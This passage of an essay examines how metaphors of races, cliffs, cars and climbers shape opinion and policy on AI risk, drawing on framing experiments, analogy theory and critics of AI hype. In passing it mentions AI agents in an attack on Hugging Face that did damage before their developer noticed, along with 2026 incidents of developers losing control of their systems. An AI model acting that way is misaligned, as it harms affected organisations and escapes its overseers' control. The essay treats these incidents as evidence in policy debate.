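The finding that people don't notice the influence has held up better. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the metaphors also influenced people who couldn't remember them. In the 2015 analysis, about 65 percent did remember, and they were no more likely than the others to choose a policy that matched the metaphor. This doesn't show that examining a metaphor is useless, because people can remember a word without questioning it.

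All these experiments changed only a few words. In their meta-analysis of such research, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) distinguish this from framing an issue through a metaphorical concept, and point out that previous overviews had mostly covered framing through words. Bengio's mountain road metaphor includes fog, a family and missing guardrails, so an experiment that only swaps "beast" for "virus" may be a poor guide to its effects.

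*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 studies and found that scholars who analyse political texts typically studied more negative and more extreme metaphors than researchers who measure people's responses. So even if a mild metaphor about an invented city has little effect, talk of human extinction may have a larger one.

### Tests closer to the pace of AI

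In 2017, Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau tested war and race metaphors for climate change on about 3,000 people. Some read about American efforts to cut carbon emissions described as a war, and others read about them described as a race. Those who read about a war saw more urgency and risk in climate change, and said they were more willing to change their own behaviour, than those who read about a race.

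This result suggests that not every metaphor about speed sounds urgent, but it may not carry over to AI. In a race against climate change, everybody is on the same side and going faster makes them safer, whereas in an AI race the competitors are other people and speed is part of the danger. The study also measured only what participants said they were willing to do.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI policy in 2018 and published the results in 2019. Each participant read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, an appeal to common humanity, or, in the control group, no message. They then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and working with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. On average, participants mildly agreed with both. Those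 who had read about the risk of war agreed more with cooperation than with investment.

The survey tested arguments about a race rather than the race metaphor itself, because both policy questions mentioned an arms race and so even the control group read the phrase. It does suggest that the phrase doesn't commit people to trying to win, since they can accept that there is an arms race and still want to end it. The survey also dates from 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and most participants had probably thought very little about AI.

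In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the most common, at about 10 percent each, followed by search engines at 9 percent. Only 57 people, or 0.5 percent, compared AI to a thief. None of the 20 groups is about a race, a vehicle or a cliff, but the researchers had asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works", so people who think that AI companies are racing would have had little reason to mention it.

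The survey also measured trust in AI and willingness to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, response date and experience with AI tools accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust. The metaphor groups accounted for another 3 percent, and for 2 percent of the variation in willingness to use AI. Automated scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI sound accounted for a further 6 percent of the variation in trust and 5 percent in willingness. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Calling AI a thief might make someone distrust it, but people who already distrust AI are also more likely to call it a thief. Participants gave their metaphor before answering the trust questions, which may have strengthened the correlation.

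Researchers could easily adapt the crime experiments to AI. They could give everyone the same article, except for an opening sentence that described AI development as a race, a drive towards a cliff, a drive through fog, or simply as fast. They could then ask whether the government should slow it down. As in the original research, they could first ask another group what to do about an actual cliff or an actual race, and use the answers to record a prediction before anyone saw the results.

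Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that opinion is about evenly split and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of finding a true difference *d* between two groups, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Each group then needs roughly

*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 3.92 / *d*²

people. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

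| True difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 18 points | about 120 |
| 8 points | about 610 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |

An experiment with four versions of the article would therefore need more than 6,000 readers to detect differences of 5 points. Even Steen and colleagues' largest experiment had only about 340 people per wording, so it is good evidence against an effect of 18 points but not against one of 5.

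### Five routes into law

A metaphor could also affect policy without changing public opinion first. In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which metaphors can influence how a society governs a technology:

1. *Invention.* Some scholars think that describing electric cars as computers on wheels helped to keep engineers interested in them in the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its own electric car. In the Soviet Union, philosophers rejected the analogy between people and machines, which steered researchers away from trying to build machines that think.
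2. *Research on the effects.* The comparison between software code and legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does to society.
3. *The political agenda.* Campaigners who emphasised gruesome injuries helped to get bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. They have had less success with "killer robots".
4. *Making policy.* Officials who regard AI as a product will naturally turn to product safety law, which can miss dangers that arise during development. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, was a danger of this kind.
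5. *Legislation and the courts.* In the mid-2000s, American courts compared search engines to newspaper editorials when they ruled on censorship. In more recent lawsuits, artists have called image generators collage tools that contain compressed copies of their work, while critics of that comparison prefer an art inspector who measures pictures without keeping them.

Maas's 55 analogies cover what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. For each one he lists the policy questions it raises. A "black box", for instance, raises questions about accountability, and an "animal" about who is liable for its behaviour. Very few of the analogies concern pace, and none involves a ship, car or cliff. The closest are AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, which draws attention to races between states, and AI as a cause of global catastrophe,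 which raises the question of a pause.

Metaphors of pace probably have little influence in court, because judges have to decide what a thing is rather than how fast it is developing. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, for example, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Whether it also protects the maker of a chatbot may depend on whether the chatbot is more like a search engine or an author.

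Legislators have to decide whether to act and how soon, so a race or cliff metaphor is more likely to influence them. Maas gives an example at the third stage, where the definition of "AI" affects which measurements people use to judge which country is ahead. A race metaphor has its effect even earlier, because it makes people want to know who is ahead.

Maas doesn't claim that metaphors are irresistible. He notes that in the 2011 crime study, most people in the virus group still favoured law and order, though by a smaller majority. Others describe the study less carefully. Cheng and colleagues, for example, write that the virus metaphor made people endorse rehabilitation over punishment, although 56 percent of the students who read it preferred enforcement.

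### Influence or justification

For more than a decade, the US military called the internet and related systems "cyberspace" and treated it as another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas writes that this had strong consequences, including support for the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises the same case, calling the term "strategic rhetoric" that helped to justify the military's role.

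The two descriptions suggest different causes. Officers may have come to think of computer networks as territory and concluded that somebody had to defend it, or they may have already wanted the job and chosen a word that made it sound like the military's responsibility. In either case, the military would have used the word before Cyber Command was created, so the order of events can't show which happened.

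Thibodeau and Boroditsky's own examples have the same problem. They point out that after President Reagan declared a war on drugs, sentences grew longer and the US imprisonment rate more than quadrupled. But a president who already wanted longer sentences would have had good reason to call it a war. They also mention a police force that hunted a serial rapist for 15 months and kept information secret in order to trap him, although sharing it might have prevented some of his 11 attacks. The criminologist George Kelling called the girls he attacked victims "of a metaphor", because the police saw themselves as hunters. But the officers might equally have kept quiet because they thought a trap was the quickest way to catch him.

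A strong example of a metaphor shaping policy is a crime-prevention programme in Chicago run by an epidemiologist, who treated violence with the methods used against AIDS and tuberculosis. The metaphor supplied the content of the policy, since few people would think to interrupt the spread of violence from person to person without first comparing it to a disease.

There is little evidence that talk of an AI race has changed opinions or policies. Technology companies had commercial reasons to welcome the AI Action Plan and to oppose SB 1047, whatever they thought about China. The Biden and Trump administrations used the race metaphor to support opposite policies on chips, which suggests that it didn't determine the policy of at least one of them.

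Some kinds of evidence could help to separate influence from justification:

| Evidence | If the metaphor influenced the policy | If the politician chose it to suit the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Private papers | The metaphor appears before the politician has a view | The view appears first |
| A change of mind | The politician adopts a new metaphor, then a new policy | The politician adopts a new policy, then a new metaphor |
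| Details of the policy | Some make sense only in terms of the metaphor | All of them serve aims the politician already had |

Amodei fits the right-hand column on the second test. He wrote in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, but he didn't revise his bus metaphor to reflect that view until November. This evidence comes from one man's published essays, and he may have changed his mental picture long before he wrote about it.

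An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could send legislators' offices briefings with the same facts but different metaphors, chosen at random, and compare how the legislators voted. But the US Congress has only 535 voting members. Even if all of them took part, with about 267 in each group, the formula above gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 12 percentage points. The experiment could therefore miss an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

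A metaphor used to justify a decision can also influence other people. A senator who opposes regulation for commercial reasons may talk about a race because it persuades colleagues who have no such reasons. Lobbyists' willingness to pay for this kind of message is only weak evidence that it works, because they can't easily tell which of their messages worked either. Opponents of SB 1047 used the warning about China and the bill failed, but supporters of the ban on state AI laws also used it, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

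### How large an effect, and on whom

The early estimates of about 18 points are probably too high. The first experiment that changed only one word had about 120 people in each group, so a difference had to reach 12 or 13 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 5 points, an experiment of that size could get a significant result only by overestimating it. Later, larger experiments found differences from roughly zero to 8 points, depending on the measure and the scoring. A reasonable guess is that the true effect is about 5 points, though it could still be zero.

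That guess applies to people who read one short text that opens with the metaphor and immediately give their opinion. Nearly all of the participants were American students or paid online volunteers, and they were judging a city they had never heard of. The experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, let alone until an election. Each participant also read only one metaphor, whereas people who follow AI news hear about races from one politician and cliffs from another, and the effects of the two metaphors may partly cancel out.

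It is less clear who is easiest to influence. In 2011, 63 percent of answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor, compared with 49 percent from Republicans. About half would match by chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky thought that Republicans might be less open to new ideas. Republicans may instead have already had firm views on crime. The difference may also have been a fluke, because the models that best fitted the 2015 data included no such difference between the parties.

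If people with firm views are less swayed by metaphors, metaphors should affect opinions on AI policy more than opinions on crime, because fewer people have made up their minds about AI policy. They should have less effect on legislators who have already taken a public position. A 5-point shift among voters could decide a close referendum on pausing AI, but a shift of that size would not have changed the outcome of a 99 to 1 vote.

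## When a comparison counts as an argument

A metaphor might sway five people in a hundred without giving any of them a good reason to change their minds. Whether it should persuade them depends on the argument behind it, if there is one. An argument from analogy, such as Reid's argument for life on other planets, has this form: the source has features A and outcome B, and the target also has features A, so we can expect outcome B in the target. The conclusion is never certain, but such arguments range from worthless to strong.

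### What makes an analogy strong

Counting similarities doesn't show whether a comparison supports a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of swans and lines. If one swan is the same colour as a second, and the second is the same colour as a third, then the first and third are the same colour too. The same is true of lines and their lengths. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this similarity that lines of the same length do.

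The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two conditions for an argument by analogy. There must be a clear connection in the source between the features it shares with the target and the feature being inferred, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. An important known difference between the source and the target can therefore defeat the argument, however many similarities there are.

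An earlier philosopher, Mary Hesse, wanted the connection to be causal, which seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he thought it would probably attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment to test this. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this one, but they went together so regularly that his guess was reasonable.

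Judges often argue about the second condition. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable for a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, partly because the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But a workman injured by a defective crane lost his case, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the workman's chance to inspect it mattered more than the resemblance.

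### The train again

In the invented sentence about a train picking up speed on track that crews are still laying, A is the train moving faster than the crews can work, and B is a derailment. The connection between A and B is very clear in the source, because a train needs rails.

In the target, A is capability that grows faster than safety understanding, and B is a catastrophe. The connection between them is much weaker, because people can use something for a long time without understanding it, while a train can't go on without track. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anybody knew how it relieved pain. So the argument fails if its conclusion is that disaster *will* follow.

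One way to repair the argument is to conclude only that disaster *could* follow, as Bengio did with his road in the fog. The other is to add a fact about AI that restores the connection. Aspirin stays in the bottle until somebody takes it, while AI agents can act on their own, quickly and in large numbers. The attack on Hugging Face showed that they can do damage before their developer notices. This makes a better argument, but its support now comes mostly from the new fact and very little from the comparison with a train.

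Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, summarises the philosopher John Norton's view that a fact about the particular case justifies each good inference by analogy, and that philosophers should stop looking for a general formula. Galileo, for example, saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sun first, so he concluded that the moon had mountains. The inference was good because light and shadow work the same way in both places.

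On Norton's view, someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should study AI rather than trains. But people often turn to an analogy because they don't yet know the relevant facts, and then they can't use his theory to decide which analogies to take seriously.

An analogy can still suggest what to investigate. In 1934 a pharmacologist called Schaumann noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which he had previously seen only with morphine. The similarity led him to guess that meperidine might relieve pain too, but the evidence that it did came from tests on animals and then people. Comparing AI development to a car could likewise prompt someone to find out how quickly developers can stop a training run, but they could get the answer only from the developers' records.

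### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complains that people choose comparisons for the pictures they evoke and then treat them as models of how AI will behave. One of his examples is from Ajeya Cotra, who compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't compare it to raising a golden retriever.

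He accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows that a carefully raised AI *could* turn on people. It doesn't show that this is likely, because the retriever comparison is an equally good reason to expect the opposite. He also thinks that people who worry about AI hold their opponents' comparisons to a higher standard than their own. They readily explain why AI is not like Google Maps, but are less critical of comparisons like the chimpanzee.

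Most of the ten comparisons on Barnett's list concern what AI is, but one, Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice, concerns pace. Barnett's complaint applies to other metaphors about pace too. Someone who already wants AI to slow down will find a cliff a more natural metaphor than a race, and an audience that hears only about the cliff may not realise the speaker chose it.

Barnett thinks analogies are fine for explaining an idea or showing how someone pictures a problem. They can also support a forecast if they belong to a set of similar cases that shows how often something happens, but then the speaker has to look for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones. Someone who used the *Titanic* this way would have to count the ships that arrived safely, as nearly all did. That safety record would be reassuring if developing AI were like an ordinary Atlantic crossing, but people disagree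 about whether it is.

David Manheim replied beneath the post that Barnett had no real alternative to analogy, since the systems don't exist yet and nobody can study them directly. Barnett had also described the future he expected, in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and fill "human-shaped holes" in it. He called this a picture, not an argument, but also a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim pointed out that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, which suggests that moving in a straight line is simpler or better. He described Barnett's approach as "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and thought that an open analogy at least made the argument clear.

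Manheim is right that a forecast about future systems has to compare them with something, but some comparisons are much easier to check than others. METR's forecasts compare future AI systems with earlier ones on similar tasks. If time horizons double every four months, they should be eight times as long in a year, and anyone can check that when the year is over. It is harder to say what an AI would have to do next year to show that it isn't like a chimpanzee. Manheim himself thought analogies would be better if people tied them to concrete predictions.

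Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested that writers compare each analogy with a plausible rival and explain why they prefer the one they chose. He saw some value in the chimpanzee analogy, because many people compare AI to a child and assume that good parenting will make it moral. He also thought that giving up analogies altogether would be a mistake, since most people need something concrete.

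### Boaz Barak's objections

The computer scientist Boaz Barak uses metaphors in his teaching and research, but he distrusts articles that argue AI is nothing new because it is just like something else. He is equally suspicious of using such a comparison to predict that AI will certainly have some effect. He considers modern AI a fundamentally new kind of object, so a comparison can show at most that one aspect of AI, or one type of system, resembles something familiar.

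One of Barak's examples is the "stochastic parrot". Language models are trained to predict the next word or part of a word. Barak compared two versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and calculated that the larger one gave the correct word or part a probability of about 18 percent, against 14 percent for the smaller one. By this measure the larger version was slightly better at imitating text, but it got 94 percent of three-digit subtractions right, while the smaller one got 9 percent.

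This is also a problem for metaphors about speed. Someone who watched only the guessing score, as a driver watches a speedometer, would have seen a small change and missed a new ability.

Barak is equally suspicious of a metaphor he likes. He thinks training an AI resembles human learning more than statistics. If so, AI systems, like children, should benefit a lot from a curriculum that starts with easy material. He had seen no convincing demonstration of this, so he kept the metaphor but didn't rely on that inference.

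Barak, writing in 2023, also objects to comparing AI to a new species with a bigger brain, because intelligence is not a single number. Even among leading mathematicians, each can prove theorems that others can't. So it can be misleading to speak of AI "overtaking" people, as if both were on the same track. AI models have become far more capable since then, but they can still be better than people at some things and worse at others.

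### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, use a comparison to introduce an argument and then state the argument without it, which makes it easier to see how much the comparison adds. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Without it she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

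They argue that making AI safer could be like giving her the chalk. The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we take safety measures than if we don't.
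4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't take safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, because anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to decide which premise to give up. But they also think the argument is hard to answer.

Suppose that an AI system gains one unit of power a year and has a 50 percent chance of failing each year. On average, it will first fail in the second year, when it has 2 units of power. If safety measures reduce the yearly chance to 10 percent, it will on average first fail in the tenth year, when it has 10 units. The safety measures make failure less likely in any given year, but the first failure is likely to be worse because the system will probably be more powerful by then.

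The first premise, that failure is certain, holds in the example because the yearly chance of failure stays the same. If that chance starts at 25 percent and halves every year, the system has about a 58 percent chance of never failing. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve like this indefinitely, because it depends on fallible programmers and regulators. Near-perfect safety also needs fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. If AI helps with safety too, protection and danger may stay roughly balanced, but then even a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

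Cappelen and colleagues may be right that the risk can never reach zero. But if it stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the average wait for a failure would be 1,000 years. Most people would want those years, especially if AI was curing diseases during them. They call it speculative to count on such benefits, and point out that a powerful AI could create a terrible virus as well as cure cancer. That is a fair warning, but the argument now depends on estimates of benefits and harms, not just on the certainty of an eventual failure.

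Cappelen and colleagues themselves provide a good counterexample to premise 2, that later failures are worse. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack is on the town and is much bigger, but you have saved 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a challenge to premise 3, but it seems to be a problem for premise 2 instead, because the first disaster really is bigger and the world is still better off.

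They reply that the real case is less certain. The village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself, and an AI industry that looks safe might attract more money and reach disaster sooner.

A fall also stops getting worse above the height at which it kills the climber, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a note. They suggest that AI may have no such limit, since it could do worse things than kill everyone. But if extinction is the worst realistic outcome, then once AI is powerful enough to cause it, delaying the failure gives people more time without making it any worse.

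People can also prepare for a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea because, although they would help the climber go higher, they would also let her slow her fall. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures could keep up with very powerful AI, since undoing damage is usually harder than causing it.

**The third premise is that safety measures lead to more powerful AI.** Whether this is true depends on the measure. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is much like giving the climber chalk, because it makes the product more useful and encourages the company to build a bigger model. A limit on how powerful AI may become is more like telling the climber to stay at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. So even if the argument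 is sound, it counts against making AI safer as a way to keep advancing it, and may be a reason to slow down.

Premise 4, that we shouldn't make things worse, has exceptions, such as keeping a promise that will have slightly bad results. Cappelen and colleagues think it would be desperate to rely on these exceptions to avoid the argument's conclusion, and they are probably right.

The climber story shows that a safety measure can be harmful, which many people might otherwise find hard to believe, but it doesn't support any premise about AI. It also makes premise 1 seem more certain than it is. We accept that the climber will fall because it is part of the story, but somebody would have to show that AI will fail. The story also leaves out an obvious option, climbing down.

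### Who decides

Some critics, including James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, object to talk of fast, dangerous AI for political reasons. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he writes that when tech leaders say "we can't stop progress", they mean "you can't stop us". He argues that executives describe artificial general intelligence as if it were coming "whether we like it or not", which hides the decisions and investments that produce it.

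There is some evidence that researchers do this too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that almost none discussed the money, chips, data centres or politics that AI depends on, and that most took its growing capability as given. The review covered only papers on existential risk, so it can't show whether other writing on AI is better.

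The objection applies to Amodei's original bus, which nobody could stop, but not to a call to brake, which assumes that the driver can. When Sanders talks about a driver and a cliff, he is arguing that people should make a decision. The car metaphor can still be vague about who the driver is, and "we must slow down" makes little sense when addressed to people who don't own a data centre.

A chief executive who means only that his rivals will carry on if he stops should say so, because a law or an agreement can change what rivals do. Likewise, the worry that talk of a race helps to start one matters only if people could choose to do something else.

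### Danger as advertising

O'Sullivan also thinks that warnings about superintelligence help to sell it. A company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook the usual measures of a business, which he offers as an explanation for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Bareis and colleagues also write that powerful companies promote the idea of AGI to raise their own value. Like a driver who boasts that his car is almost too fast to control, a company that warns about superintelligence also advertises the power of its technology.

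This is a good reason to discount what companies say about their own products, but a profitable claim can still be true. For example, a drug company profits from warning people about heart disease, which is a real danger.

Not everyone who gives these warnings has something to sell, which weakens the objection that the warnings are marketing. Bengio runs a non-profit, and Saunders gave up his job at OpenAI. Hugging Face had no interest in advertising OpenAI's agents when it disclosed the attack on its systems. Someone who distrusts the companies can set aside their speeches and still consider the outside investigations.

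The advertising theory also explains warnings about tomorrow's products better than admissions about today's, such as OpenAI's account of the same attack.

### Attention to present harms

O'Sullivan also complains that people who talk about future catastrophe neglect harm AI is already doing. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices direct their movements and monitor their bathroom breaks, and moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse all day to train filters. He thinks that these problems need ordinary politics, but that they seem trivial compared with the end of the world.

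O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, makes the case more cautiously. He accepts that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but thinks they have limited time and political capital. His best example is the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. The commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did little about the products the companies were already selling. Sam Altman similarly proposed licences for future models while avoiding hard questions about existing ones.

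O'Shaughnessy also doubted that AI's rapid progress would continue. It has continued in the three years since, which weakens his case for treating the future danger as hypothetical. This doesn't affect his point about attention, because even a real danger can draw attention away from others.

One common reply compares AI to climate change. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* includes a parody in which somebody argues that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already causing hurricanes and wildfires. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected that future climate change is a continuation of today's process, while today's AI might never lead to superintelligence.

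His objection would defeat the claim that present harms make a future catastrophe likely. But the parody supports a weaker conclusion, that harm today is no reason to dismiss a different harm later, and this doesn't require the two harms to have the same cause. Neither the objection nor the parody answers O'Shaughnessy's question about how much time governments will spend on each kind of harm.

A better reply is that some measures help with both current harms and future catastrophes. If developers had to report incidents and let outsiders test their models, regulators would learn about existing products as well as future dangers. Preparing hospitals for cyberattacks, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, would protect patients now. But a rule about bathroom breaks in warehouses would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and it may well compete with catastrophe prevention for legislators' time.

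The laws O'Sullivan cites are mixed evidence. He says that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but set its strictest requirements for the most powerful models. He acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms and also has a section on the risks of the largest models. To show that talk of catastrophe took attention away, he would need to show that these governments would otherwise have done more for people like the warehouse workers. Fear of a catastrophe may instead have got AI onto the agenda and drawn attention to other problems too.

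### Taking the metaphor out

A quick way to test any of these comparisons is to restate its claim without relying on ships, races or cars, and then see what evidence is left. The restatement should say who is doing what, what might go wrong and how soon.

Sanders's remark about hitting the brakes before a cliff can be restated roughly as "Congress should ban superintelligence, because companies may build it before anyone can control it, and it could then kill a vast number of people." There is good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, and the incidents of 2026 show that developers don't always control the systems they have. The evidence that superintelligence would kill people is mostly expert opinion, and the experts disagree widely. A driver can see roughly where a cliff is, but the restated claim gives no date because nobody knows one.

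Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is harder to restate because people mean different things by winning, as the dispute over chip exports showed, and each meaning needs different evidence.

The test also applies to critics. O'Sullivan calls executives "prophets" and superintelligence a "machine god", which makes belief in it sound like a religion. Without the religious language, part of his claim is that some executives exaggerate what they can build because doing so brings in money. Investors' records and independent tests of the models could help show whether he is right.
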